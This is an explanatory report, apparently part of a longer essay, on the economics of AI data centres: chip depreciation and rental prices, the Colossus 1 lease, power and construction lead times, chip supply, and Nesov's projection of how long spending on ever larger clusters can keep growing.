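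The investor Michael Burry believes that the depreciation lives are still too long. He estimates that the largest technology companies will understate their depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replies that better software keeps old hardware productive. The accounting scholar Rajgopal (2026) argues in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that this does not settle the dispute, because a chip that still works may earn too little to justify what the company paid for it. He also distinguishes what a chip will earn in its owner's business from what a buyer would pay for it today. For specialised equipment, the sale price can be far lower because nobody else needs it.

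### Putting new chips in an old building

A building can outlast several generations of chips, but it may not suit the later ones. A rack of ordinary servers draws 5–10 kilowatts. The racks in Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus draw about 142 kilowatts, and the Rubin Ultra racks Nvidia plans for around 2028 would draw about 600.

On that campus, about 167 megawatts reach the computing equipment, enough for 1,170 of today's racks or 278 of the 600-kilowatt ones. Each new rack needs more than four times the electricity and cooling that the building's designers allowed per rack, so the owner has to install heavier power distribution and larger coolant pipes, and may end up using only a fraction of the floor. Buildings that rely on air cooling need a bigger conversion, because racks above about 100 kilowatts generally need liquid flowing through plates on the chips. The owner also has to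 replace much of the network, since faster chips need faster links.

Lee and Greenbaum report that data centres designed less than two years ago may lack the power and cooling for the next generation of chips. New AI data centres increasingly cost $15–20 million per megawatt, compared with about $10 million for earlier cloud facilities. Even so, Lee and Greenbaum's baseline assumes that existing sites will provide 15% of the data centre space that AI needs in 2026 and 30% in 2031.

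Land, substations and grid connections are much easier to reuse because they work with any chips. By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, power infrastructure is only 5% of a campus's cost, but an existing grid connection may be worth far more than its owner paid because getting a new one can take years. On SpaceX's October 2026 earnings call, chief executive Elon Musk said that power, cooling and infrastructure limited AI deployment more than chips did, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Eyes SpaceX-Tesla Merger, Huang Pitches 'Financeable' Chips*.

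Nesov expects companies to reuse their sites after a slowdown, replacing older chips with each new generation. By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, this would cut the cost of a new one-gigawatt cluster from $41 billion to $28 billion plus the cost of converting the site. Reuse helps less while clusters are growing quickly, because existing sites are too small for the new clusters.

### What old chips rent for

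Rents are the best public evidence of what old chips are worth, because few owners sell their chips. The rent for an H100 fell for more than two years and then rose. The table combines several price measures, so small differences between its rows mean little. The September 2026 price from the trading platform Ornn comes from 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, and the October price comes from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Zeoli collected the other prices.

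| Date | Rent of one H100 per hour | Type of price |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | over $8 | market |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | spot |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | spot |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | one-year contract |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | one-year contract |
| 7 September 2026 | $3.28 | Ornn |
| 14 September 2026 | $2.75 | spot |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | completed transactions |

Advertised prices are higher than completed ones. In mid-October the median advertised rent was $3.53, from a sample of 36 listings.

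Zuckerberg said in the October interview on the podcast *Cheeky Pint* that even an H100 was worth more than it had been a year before, because computing capacity was still scarce. Rental prices support his claim. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, using Ornn's data, found that H100 rents had risen 35% since January and that six-year-old A100s had also become more expensive, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Rents for every model the firm tracked were 9–143% higher than if they had declined steadily to zero over six years. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, which gives it a reason to publicise such figures, but the transaction prices moved in the same direction.

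The A100 is the best guide to what a chip is worth over its whole life. Amazon rented it out for $4.10 an hour in 2020, and six years later it rents for $1.02–1.58, a decline of about 18% a year. Zeoli puts the cash cost of running one at about 40 cents an hour, mostly for data centre space, so an old A100 still rents for around three times what it costs to run. In August 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave signed a contract to rent out A100s until 2029.

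Zeoli also works out what an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server, network and storage, would have earned. If it is in use 70% of the time and costs 40 cents an hour to run, it earns $32,500 after running costs in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. At $2.35 an hour, it would then earn about $12,000 a year for three more years. The total is roughly $101,000, half of it from the first two years.

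This owner was fortunate to buy during a severe shortage. Someone who bought the same chip a year later for the same price would have missed the first year's $32,500 in rent and earned $32,500 over the next two years, which is less than the chip cost. That buyer would need rent from later years to make up the difference.

### Colossus 1

One large frontier cluster has already gone from training its owner's models to serving someone else's. In 2024, Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, built Colossus 1 in Memphis in 122 days. The cluster grew to about 220,000 chips and 300 megawatts. In May 2026, about two years later, Anthropic agreed to rent all of it. Anthropic said it would use the capacity mainly to relax usage limits for Claude customers, which is inference work.

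Accounts differ on why SpaceX leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Musk wrote that he was comfortable leasing it because the company had already moved training to the newer Colossus 2 (Willison, 2026, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*). Bloomberg reported technical problems, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced Grok models on three campuses together, but the links from Colossus 1 to the other two, more than ten miles away, caused delays. Colossus 1 also had an ageing network and several generations of chips, while the newer campuses had mostly Blackwells.

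Both accounts could be true, since a failed attempt to link the campuses would be a good reason to move training to the new one. Old or slow network equipment is a more likely cause of such a failure than distance, because ten miles of fibre delays a signal by less than a tenth of a millisecond.

Mixing chips also seems to explain less of Colossus 1's low reported utilisation than some coverage suggests. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, citing a report by the investment bank Mirae Asset, lists roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. It puts utilisation at 11%, compared with 40% or more at Meta and Google, and attributes the gap to fast chips waiting for slow ones. But H100s and H200s have the same peak arithmetic speed, and a GB200 is about two and a half times as fast. If every GB200 slowed to the pace of an H100,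 the cluster would still have 88% of its peak computing power. If the 11% figure is right, something else must have caused most of the loss, such as the network, the software or a lack of work.

Colossus 1 was a poor training cluster partly because xAI assembled it so quickly, so a well-designed cluster may take longer to become obsolete. Colossus 1's weaknesses matter much less for inference. Running a model to answer users takes only a small group of chips at a time, so groups with different chips can work in parallel without waiting for each other.

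The price is harder to interpret because it covers capacity at Colossus 2 as well as the older Colossus 1. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026, and either side can leave with 90 days' notice (SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison 2026). If that payment were for Colossus 1 alone, it would come to about $7.80 per chip-hour for a cluster of mostly H100s and H200s, more than Ornn's September price for a new Blackwell B200. Mirae Asset estimated that Colossus 1 alone could earn $5–6 billion a year. That is $2.60–3.10 per chip-hour, much closer to the market price.

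Morningstar suggested that SpaceX would recover its investment in under a month, but this estimate appears to leave out the cost of the chips. Morningstar compared the monthly payment of $1.25 billion with a cost of $2.7 million per megawatt. It also calculated that payback would take 2.2 months if the cost doubled, which implies about 1.1 months at the original cost. That is an investment of about $1.4 billion, enough for roughly 500 megawatts. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, the computing equipment for 500 megawatts would cost $14 billion, or more than 11 months of payments.

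A complete H100 campus costs about $49,000 per chip on the breakdown given earlier, so Colossus 1, with 220,000 chips, would cost about $10.8 billion. At Mirae Asset's rents and running costs of 40 cents per chip-hour, SpaceX would need two to two and a half years to earn that back. That is a very good result for a cluster that had already trained models for its owner.

The short notice period makes the income uncertain. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Musk described the original arrangement as a 180-day lease and wrote that SpaceX had requested the short term. He said SpaceX might need the capacity back. An owner who expects an old cluster to be worthless would normally want the longest lease it could get.

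The two companies have since enlarged the deal. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* reports that Anthropic's filing of 10 November 2026 puts its commitments at up to $120.5 billion, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. Either company can give 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. The higher price covers more capacity, so it still does not show what Colossus 1 alone is worth.

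This second use has become large. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, Anthropic provided 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. Total revenue was $14.58 billion, so Anthropic's share was about $1.7 billion a month. Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026) reports that SpaceX's AI revenue comes mainly from renting out data centre capacity, and less from its own models.

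### How much depends on the shortage

Scarcity explains much of the rise in rents. In early September an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour and a B200 for $6.75, but the B200 did two and a half times as much arithmetic, so an hour's worth of H100 work cost only $2.70 on the newer chip. Customers probably wouldn't have paid $3.28 for the older one if they could have rented enough B200s. Anthropic's amended filing also describes short-term capacity, which the company buys when demand exceeds its long-term supply, as more expensive. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the company expected to spend $5.0 billion on such capacity in a single quarter.

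Rents would fall if supply caught up. B200 rents rose about 120% between January and October, which suggests that they began the year at roughly $3 an hour. If they returned to that level and customers paid the same price per operation on both chips, an H100 would rent for about $1.20. Its owner's income after running costs would fall by almost two-thirds from the October level, but the chip would still be worth running. In a deeper glut, rents could fall to the cost of running the chips, and old clusters would have almost no value apart from their sites.

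Newer chips do more work per watt, so an operator short of electricity may also replace old chips that still work, as Feeley notes. At September 2026 rents, this would not have been worthwhile. Abilene uses two to three kilowatts per Blackwell chip, depending on whether the figure includes cooling, and Colossus 1 uses about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. A B200 earned twice the rent of an H100 but needed about one and a half to just over two times the power. An owner who replaced H100s with B200s would therefore have earned at most about a third more per megawatt, and would have had to buy the new chips. More efficient generations will make replacement more attractive, especially if old chips become cheap to rent.

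Slower growth could strengthen or weaken the argument for a limit, depending on the cause. If AI earns less than investors hoped, companies will build smaller clusters and need less inference, so the rents of old clusters will fall when their owners most need the income. If power or chip manufacturing holds back new clusters while demand remains strong, old ones will keep their value for longer. Conditions in 2026 were close to the second case, so that year's high rents are weak evidence of what would happen in the first.

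### Which parts are specific to training

The chips themselves are not closely tied to one use. The same H100 can train a small model, answer users or generate synthetic data, and its hourly rent is the same for each. Standard prices are also emerging. In late 2026 S&P Global launched daily price assessments for renting H100s and three newer Nvidia models, as it has long done for electricity and gas. Most of the value a chip loses after two years is due to age, however the chip is used.

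The network between racks is much more specific to training, because inference can run with far less networking. Networking made up about a fifth of the cost of the H100 campus, and the cluster's next use may not need much of it. The owner also loses the advantage of having all the chips in one system.

| Part | Cost per gigawatt | Useful for | Loss of value in the next use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | about $23 billion | 2 years of frontier training, then several years of other work | small, apart from ageing |
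| Networking, storage and other equipment | about $5 billion | about as long as the chips | large for the links between racks |
| Buildings and cooling | $11 billion | about 20 years, perhaps less with new racks | small for inference on the same chips, larger for newer chips |
| Power infrastructure | $2 billion | 25 years or more | almost none, and possibly a gain |

The costs in the table are Van Nieuwerburgh's, and the last column is a judgement based on the evidence above. Van Nieuwerburgh compares AI chips with aircraft. Both have many possible users, but a chip is still riskier for a lender because its useful life is shorter and depends on how quickly AI technology changes, and because future demand for it is less certain.

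Rents provide an estimate of the cost of two years at the frontier. If rents fall 18% a year, as they did for the A100, a chip earns about half of its six-year income in its first two years. An owner who trains on a one-gigawatt cluster for two years and then rents it out would therefore use up about $14 billion of the equipment's $28 billion value. That is $7 billion a year, half of what it would cost if the equipment were worthless after two years. Nesov's estimate also implies that the hardware keeps some value. He expects a year's use of a frontier system to cost an AI company about a third of the price of its computing hardware, so two years' use would repay the owner only about two-thirds of that price.

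The second premise is therefore too strong as a description of 2026. But reselling or renting out old clusters would fund little of a rapid expansion. If the next cluster costs five times as much as the last one, recovering half the cost of the old equipment would pay for only about 7% of the new cluster. Recovering the old cluster's full $41 billion cost would pay for a fifth. The value of old clusters would matter much more if each new one cost about the same as the one before.

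## How quickly can larger clusters be powered and built?

Since old clusters can pay for only a small part of a much larger one, growth depends on how fast companies can build new clusters. The fourth premise of the argument for a limit is that power and capital cannot keep up with this growth for long. Even a company with unlimited money would have to wait for electricity, buildings and chips.

### How much power the largest runs will need

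On present trends, the largest training run of 2030 will need 4–16 gigawatts, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Power grows more slowly than training compute, and Epoch AI's 2024 study of scaling to 2030 shows why. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 megawatts including cooling. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 would be 5,000 times as large. By then, Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much arithmetic per watt, a switch to 8-bit numbers to double that, and training runs to last three times as long:

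5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 200 times the power, or about 6 gigawatts

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gets its 9-gigawatt figure by assuming that the power of the leading system keeps doubling every year. According to the paper, a 2-gigawatt system is likely feasible in 2028, but a 9-gigawatt system, which would need the output of nine nuclear reactors, would face severe problems with permits and equipment.

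No site comes close yet. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which serves Anthropic, first, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment. Colossus 2, the leader in September, had about 946 and Abilene about 824. Roughly one in five of these estimates is wrong by more than a factor of 1.4, so the order of the top two is uncertain, though Cleanview's *The Third-Largest Data Center in America* also ranks the same two highest. Including cooling, each of the top two needs roughly 1.2–1.3 gigawatts.

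That exceeds what an earlier forecast implied. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) started from the 35 megawatts used by Google's Gemini Ultra run, assumed that power would multiply by 2.2 each year, and projected the first one-gigawatt training run for 2028. Sites large enough for such a run were operating in 2026, although a site does not necessarily devote all its capacity to a single run.

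Epoch AI has found that the record for power at a single site doubles every ten months. If that continues, the record will rise from New Carlisle's 1,037 megawatts to about 3.6 gigawatts in May 2028 and 9 gigawatts in mid-2029. But the largest of the plans Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should have only about 2.3 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2028. Growing from 1,037 to 2,263 megawatts in 18 months means doubling every 16 months, and at that pace the record would reach 9 gigawatts around the start of 2031.

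The list probably understates what companies will have in 2028. Epoch AI includes a planned site only once construction has started, and some builders start late and finish fast. A similar list in early 2025 would have left out Colossus 2. A company can also connect several sites for one training run, and four campuses the size of Fairwater Wisconsin would together supply 9 gigawatts.

### Waiting costs more than electricity

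At 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a 5-gigawatt site would cost about $5.7 billion a year. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, the site would cost about $205 billion, or $27–39 billion a year if the equipment lasts four to six years. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total annual cost by only 13–18%. Power plants also cost much less than the chips they power. Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that a gas plant costs about $900 per kilowatt (without carbon capture), compared with about $17,000 for the H100s that a kilowatt can run.

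The waits are much more serious. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) reports that in some US regions new power plants and large users wait more than five years for approval to connect to the grid. Buyers of new gas turbines wait four to seven years, depending on the model. Grid transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers often have backlogs of several years. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that transformers took up to two years to deliver, that developers could build a gas plant in less than two years, and that a new transmission line would take about ten.

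Training clusters are also hard for a utility to supply. Their chips work in step, so a single server's demand can change by thousands of watts within milliseconds, and the demand of all the other servers changes with it. These swings can disturb the supply to nearby homes and hospitals unless someone pays for equipment to smooth them out.

Newkirk and colleagues modelled the cost of waiting. They simulated a training site with 100,000 H100s and a peak load of about 131 megawatts at 4,317 locations across the continental United States. For each location, they designed four power supplies that would keep the chips running at least 99% of the time: an ordinary grid connection, an on-site gas plant with diesel backup, and two systems combining solar panels and batteries. One solar system converted the power to alternating current, which the grid uses. The other kept it as direct current, which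 panels produce and chips use, and saved 18% on average by avoiding the conversions.

They then added the value of the computing that the owner loses while waiting:

speed-adjusted cost per kilowatt-hour = (construction + operation + lost computing) ÷ electricity delivered

Each item is a present value, discounted at 7% a year. The lost computing is valued at $2.40 per chip-hour, the rental price of an H100.

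| Power supply | Time until it works | Cheapest in (gas takes 4 years) | Cheapest in (gas takes 3 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and batteries, direct current | 2 years | 85% of locations | 55% |
| Solar and batteries, alternating current | 2 years | none | none |
| Gas plant on site | about 4 years, or 3 in the faster case | almost none | 35% |
| Grid connection | 2.5–5 years | 15% | 9% |

Solar is the best option despite its high price. In West Texas, the direct-current design delivers electricity at 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, while industrial users in Houston pay about 5.5 cents for grid power. Solar prices vary widely by location because the batteries have to last through the longest cloudy spell. Power came out at 21 cents in dry western Colorado and 61 cents in foggy northern California, at two sites with the same annual sunshine.

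Delaying 100,000 chips by a year costs about $2.1 billion at $2.40 per chip-hour. If grid power were 21 cents per chip-hour cheaper than solar, waiting for it would save the site roughly $190 million a year, so the site would need about eleven years to recover the cost of a one-year delay.

This calculation probably overstates the cost of waiting. A company that expects a long wait for power would not buy the chips years in advance, so it loses only the rent minus the cost of the chips. On the breakdown given earlier, servers and networking cost about $43,800 per H100, or 83 cents an hour over six years, which reduces the loss from $2.40 to $1.57. Spreading the cost over four years reduces the loss to $1.15. Newkirk and colleagues found that solar and the grid break even in the median location at $1.61, so at either figure the grid would be the better choice in at least half of the country.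 Even at $1.57, a year's delay would still cost as much as seven years of more expensive electricity. Speed therefore matters more than the electricity price, but it is much less certain where solar is the better choice. October's rent of $2.74 would favour solar again, as would a frontier training run worth more to its owner than the rent.

Other assumptions affect the comparison too. The solar designs need hundreds to thousands of acres for 131 megawatts, so a one-gigawatt site would need about eight times as much land, and the model assumes that buying it causes no delay. Some of the direct-current equipment is not yet on sale at this scale. However, the grid prices leave out new substations and lines, which understates the cost of grid power. The estimates of grid waits are based on power plants seeking to connect, because there are no better data on large users.

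### Building first and connecting later

Companies have mostly chosen an option outside that comparison. They start with existing or temporary gas turbines and connect to the grid later. Colossus 2 began operating on gas turbines in January 2026 and joined the grid only around 1 December, according to Skidmore (2026) in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*. Musk says the connection will add almost a gigawatt. The utility has not confirmed this, and nobody outside SpaceX knows how many of the installed chips had power before the grid connection. Abilene also started with on-site gas and added grid power as it grew, according to Epoch AI.

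Moving this quickly brought SpaceX lawsuits and fines. In February, environmental and civil rights groups gave notice that they would sue over 27 turbines they said had no permit. Mississippi then permitted 41 turbines totaling 1.2 gigawatts, and its regulators upheld the decision in November. SpaceX has reportedly agreed to remove 69 turbines as it builds a permanent plant. The regulators have also sought about $6.1 million in fines for groundwork that the company allegedly began too early at three sites, according to ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range*. SpaceX plans to install 420,000 Blackwell chips at two new sites nearby, and at September's B200 rental prices, those chips would earn $6.1 million in a little over two hours.

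This approach may not work as well at several gigawatts. Newkirk and colleagues expect companies to run out of rental turbines and spare capacity at existing plants, and then have to join the queue for new turbines. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, one of the largest under construction, depends on ten planned gas plants. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center in Arizona* (2026) reports that SpaceX wants up to 6 gigawatts for the Arizona campus and has cited $3.6 billion in grid upgrades, about 1.5% of the campus's cost at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices. But the state's attorney general has asked the county to postpone its vote, and the site may need gas turbines until the grid can supply it.

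### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, two years later

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run would be technically possible by 2030 if someone were willing to pay for it, with a separate limit for each constraint.

| Constraint | Expected supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
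| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, was likely possible. It expected power to be the first constraint, followed by chips.

The estimate for several sites shows how much depends on a few assumptions. US data centres had about 40 gigawatts of capacity in 2024. At 15% growth a year, they would have about 90 by 2030, of which other uses would need 60, leaving 30 for AI. Epoch AI supposed that the best-supplied company would get a third of that and could put 80% of its share into one run:

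30 gigawatts × 33% × 80% ≈ 8 gigawatts

The first number now looks too low. In a more recent explainer, Epoch AI projects that US AI data centres will use 20–30 gigawatts by late 2027, so the total expected for 2030 could arrive two or more years early. The 80% share may be too high, since it assumes that the company moves most of its chips to training when a large run starts. Epoch AI expected in its 2025 report, *AI in 2030*, that running a model over its lifetime would take about as much compute as training it. If the company always split its chips evenly between training and running models, 30 gigawatts would supply a run of only about 5 gigawatts.

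The 2025 report projected roughly the same scale for 2030 but used a different method. It extended current trends and looked for reasons they might break, rather than estimating a ceiling for each input. It projected that power demand would grow 2.1-fold a year for frontier AI, compared with 1.6-fold for AI as a whole, and expected companies to meet this demand by spreading large workloads over several data centres. It still treated chips and energy as possible bottlenecks, but listed them alongside investor sentiment, regulation and the automation of AI research.

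### Chips, packaging and memory

In 2024, chip production was limited mainly by shortages of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the two. Silicon wafers were a smaller constraint, as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, needed only about 5% of its capacity for that generation of chips to produce 2 million H100s.

TSMC could package about 14,000–15,000 wafers a month in December 2023 and expected to reach 33,000–35,000 a year later. It planned to increase this capacity by 60% a year through 2026, to roughly 87,000 wafers a month. Memory makers had sold nearly all their output until 2026, and one analyst firm expected memory production to grow 45% a year to 2028. Based on this evidence, Epoch AI projected that production of AI chips would grow by 30–100% a year.

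A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one company can get a fifth of the world's supply, manufacturers must produce about 100 million for it to get that many. Epoch AI estimates that customers had received about 15 million by late 2025. The 2025 report projects that installed capacity will grow 2.3-fold a year, which would take the total past 100 million in early 2028. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more optimistic, projecting enough chip production by 2030 for a run 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's, ten times what Epoch AI considered likely overall.

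Chips are still scarce even though supply has grown rapidly. H100 rental prices rose during 2026, so demand must have grown faster than the supply of newer chips. Expanding an existing chip factory takes about two years, partly because the most advanced machines take 12–18 months to arrive from the Dutch supplier ASML. A new leading-edge factory takes four to five years, so manufacturers had to commit by about 2026 to one meant to supply chips in 2030.

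### The lead-time argument

Epoch AI's 2025 essay on lead times explains how growth could slow even if power and chips never run out. A lead time is the time from deciding to build something to having it in use, and larger projects have longer lead times. In the table, "investment" means the total value of a company's computing equipment, not the price of an individual project.

| What the company needs | Investment in computing | Lead time |
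|---|---|---|
| To rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| To buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major expansion of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI summarises this as about one extra year for every tenfold increase in compute. The argument also depends on investors, who could be ruined by scaling up a thousandfold at once if the returns disappointed. They are more likely to fund a tenfold increase, wait for the resulting products to earn money, and then decide on the next step. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. If investors wait at each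 step and the steps keep getting longer, growth slows.

Epoch AI applies this to OpenAI, which had over $15 billion worth of computing equipment in 2025, with that value growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI puts the date at around 2035.

Most of the five-year delay comes from the earlier rounds of investment also taking longer. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold increases, so the last project alone would take only about 1.8 years longer. If a round takes one year at the 2025 scale and multiplies the stock by 2.2, and later rounds lengthen according to the rule, the first five rounds take 1.0, 1.3, 1.7, 2.0 and 2.4 years. The company then passes $1 trillion partway through the sixth, in late 2034. Epoch AI says the extra wait could be as short as four months per tenfold increase,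 in which case the same calculation gives early 2032.

Epoch AI suggests that better benchmarks could let investors judge the value of a larger model before its products arrive. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money to build, and a government determined to move fast could pay for several stages at once. Epoch AI still expects lead times to slow growth noticeably.

### How long recent sites have taken

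In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that the largest US sites would take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of power, including cooling. None had yet reached that size. Epoch AI dates the start of construction from permits or satellite images of land clearing, and by default assumes that a building begins operating 150 days after its roof is finished. Its dates can therefore be wrong by months.

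The table compares forecasts from 2025 with Epoch AI's later records. The Hyperion forecast comes from the essay on lead times, and the others come from the November 2025 estimates.

| Site | Forecast in 2025 | Outcome or latest forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1 gigawatt in February 2026 | 1 gigawatt between April and early September 2026 |
| Abilene | 1 gigawatt in July 2026 | 1 gigawatt around 1 November 2026 (estimate) |
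| Fairwater Wisconsin | complete by September 2027 | complete in the second quarter of 2028 |
| Hyperion | complete in late 2029 or 2030 | complete in 2028 |

The first three slipped by two to nine months. Colossus 2 was still remarkably fast, reaching a gigawatt within 13–18 months of SpaceX's AI business buying the site in March 2025. Musk was already speaking of a gigawatt in January 2026, when satellite images showed cooling for only about 350 megawatts. Abilene took a little over two years. Both times are close to or below the 2–3 years that the essay gives for projects of $10–30 billion. Hyperion's date has moved earlier, but Epoch AI expects its first phase to start only in January 2028, so it could still slip.

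The two Colossus sites provide a rough check of the one-year rule because the same company built both. Colossus 1 opened with 100,000 H100s after 122 days. Colossus 2 had about 560,000 H100-equivalents in early April 2026, according to Epoch AI, and well over a million by the autumn. The company took 9–14 months longer to build about ten times the computing power, which fits the rule well. However, two sites are little evidence, and few builders work this fast.

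The assumption that investors wait for results before funding the next cluster has held up less well. xAI bought the Colossus 2 site only a month after expanding Colossus 1 to 200,000 chips, long before it could know what those chips would earn. Meta was already preparing Hyperion when its previous giant site, Prometheus in Ohio, had no working chips. When projects overlap, longer lead times delay each cluster but don't necessarily increase the interval between one and the next. This is probably why the record for computing capacity at one site could keep doubling every seven months while individual projects took longer. But a company with three unfinished campuses has far more to lose if demand falls short than one that builds them in turn, so overlapping only works while investors will fund the next cluster before the last one has earned anything.

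## How long can spending on clusters keep growing?

Nesov's 2025 projection puts prices and dates on the point where he expects investors to stop paying for ever larger clusters.

### Nesov's projection

*Slowdown After 2028* splits the 3.55-fold yearly growth in the largest system's computing power into cheaper computing and higher spending.

A complete H100 system cost about $45,000 per chip in 2024. The Blackwell systems of 2026 cost about $55,000 per chip, but each chip is 2.5 times as fast, so matching the speed of one H100 costs about $22,000. A dollar therefore bought about twice as much computing in 2026 as in 2024, a growth factor of 1.4 a year. Epoch AI estimates the longer trend at 1.39 a year.

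Over the same two years, the price of the largest system rose from $4–5 billion to $22–28 billion, or 2.35-fold a year. Nesov extends that growth:

2028: $25 billion × 2.35² ≈ $140 billion

2030: $140 billion × 2.35² ≈ $770 billion

He considered $140 billion borderline plausible. He thought $770 billion probably couldn't happen unless AI had become much more capable by then. If spending levels off at $140 billion, growth falls to 1.4 times a year, which gives his 22 years for another 2,000-fold rise:

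at 3.55 times a year: log 2,000 ÷ log 3.55 ≈ 6 years

at 1.4 times a year: log 2,000 ÷ log 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years

Another rise as large as that of 2022–2028 would therefore take until about 2050. That date depends heavily on spending staying completely flat, as the table shows by varying only the spending and keeping price-performance growing by a factor of 1.4 a year.

| Spending on the largest system after 2028 | Growth in training compute per year | Years to rise 2,000-fold |
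|---|---|---|
| Stays flat | 1.4 times | about 23 |
| Grows 10% a year | 1.5 times | about 18 |
| Grows 50% a year | 2.1 times | about 10 |
| Keeps growing 2.35-fold a year | 3.3 times | about 6 |

### Objections and replies

One commenter started from chip production instead of budgets, and calculated training compute as the product of chip speed per unit of area, the chip area that factories produce, the share of that area one run uses, and the length of the run. The commenter expected the first three to grow 1.35, 1.65 and 1.5 times a year for about three years. Together they would increase compute 3.3 times a year, which fits Nesov's trend. After that, one run's share of the world's chips would stop rising. Chip production might still grow 1.3 times a year and chip speed 1.2 times, so compute would grow 1.56 times a year. At that pace, another 2,000-fold rise would take 17 years.

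The commenter suspected that Nesov's estimate was lower because it held chip makers' profit margins fixed, although margins should shrink when buyers stop competing for every chip. Nesov replied that avoidable margins make up at most about 60% of a system's cost, even if nine-tenths of the price of a server is profit. Removing those margins entirely would let the same budget buy 2.5 times as much computing, which would save less than three of the 22 years. A fall in margins before 2029 would speed up growth in this decade and make the later slowdown look even sharper. A later reply put Nvidia's margin at about a quarter of a data centre's cost, and removing that would save less than a year.

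Nesov then looked to the dot-com boom to estimate long-run spending. The largest telecoms projects around 2000, by companies such as Global Crossing and Level 3, cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars. Twenty-five years later, the largest technology companies could afford about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. Similar growth after 2028 would raise spending on the largest system by nearly 10% a year and training compute by a factor of about 1.55 a year. These rates, which both sides of the exchange accepted as roughly plausible, bring the date forward from 2050 to about 2045. Nesov expects a crash in the early 2030s, followed by faster growth from a lower level. He stressed that all of this applies only if AI makes no transformative advance before 2045, which he can't rule out but doesn't particularly expect.

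Another commenter thought the projection might be too optimistic. Companies like Nvidia fund the research that improves chips, and their research budgets may stop growing if their sales do. Nesov agreed that the slowdown would be worse if computing stopped getting cheaper. But new chip technology takes many years to reach the market, so spending in the 2020s could still be improving chips in the 2030s.

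Nesov has since changed his timing. A $140 billion system in 2028 would need about 5 gigawatts, plus another $60 billion for buildings and power. By late 2025, OpenAI had announced about 7 gigawatts over three years, but spread across several sites. Nesov took this as evidence that the largest training systems of 2028 would have about 2 gigawatts, and that 5-gigawatt systems would arrive around 2030. Microsoft's plan for 2.3 gigawatts in Wisconsin by 2028 fits his estimate for that year well.

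Chips should be about twice as good by 2030, so a 5-gigawatt system built then would have about 320 times the computing power of a 2024 cluster. Abilene has about 11 times the computing power of that 2024 cluster. Going from 11 times to 320 times in four years requires growth of about 2.3 times a year, so the slowdown in this version starts earlier but is much gentler.

### What it costs to rent a system

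An AI company can rent the system it trains on instead of buying it. Nesov's 5-gigawatt system costs $200 billion, or $100 billion a year if construction takes two years. He estimates that a year's use costs about a third of the hardware price, so a tenant would pay about $45 billion a year. The owner can accept less per year than it spends because the buildings and older chips keep bringing in revenue.

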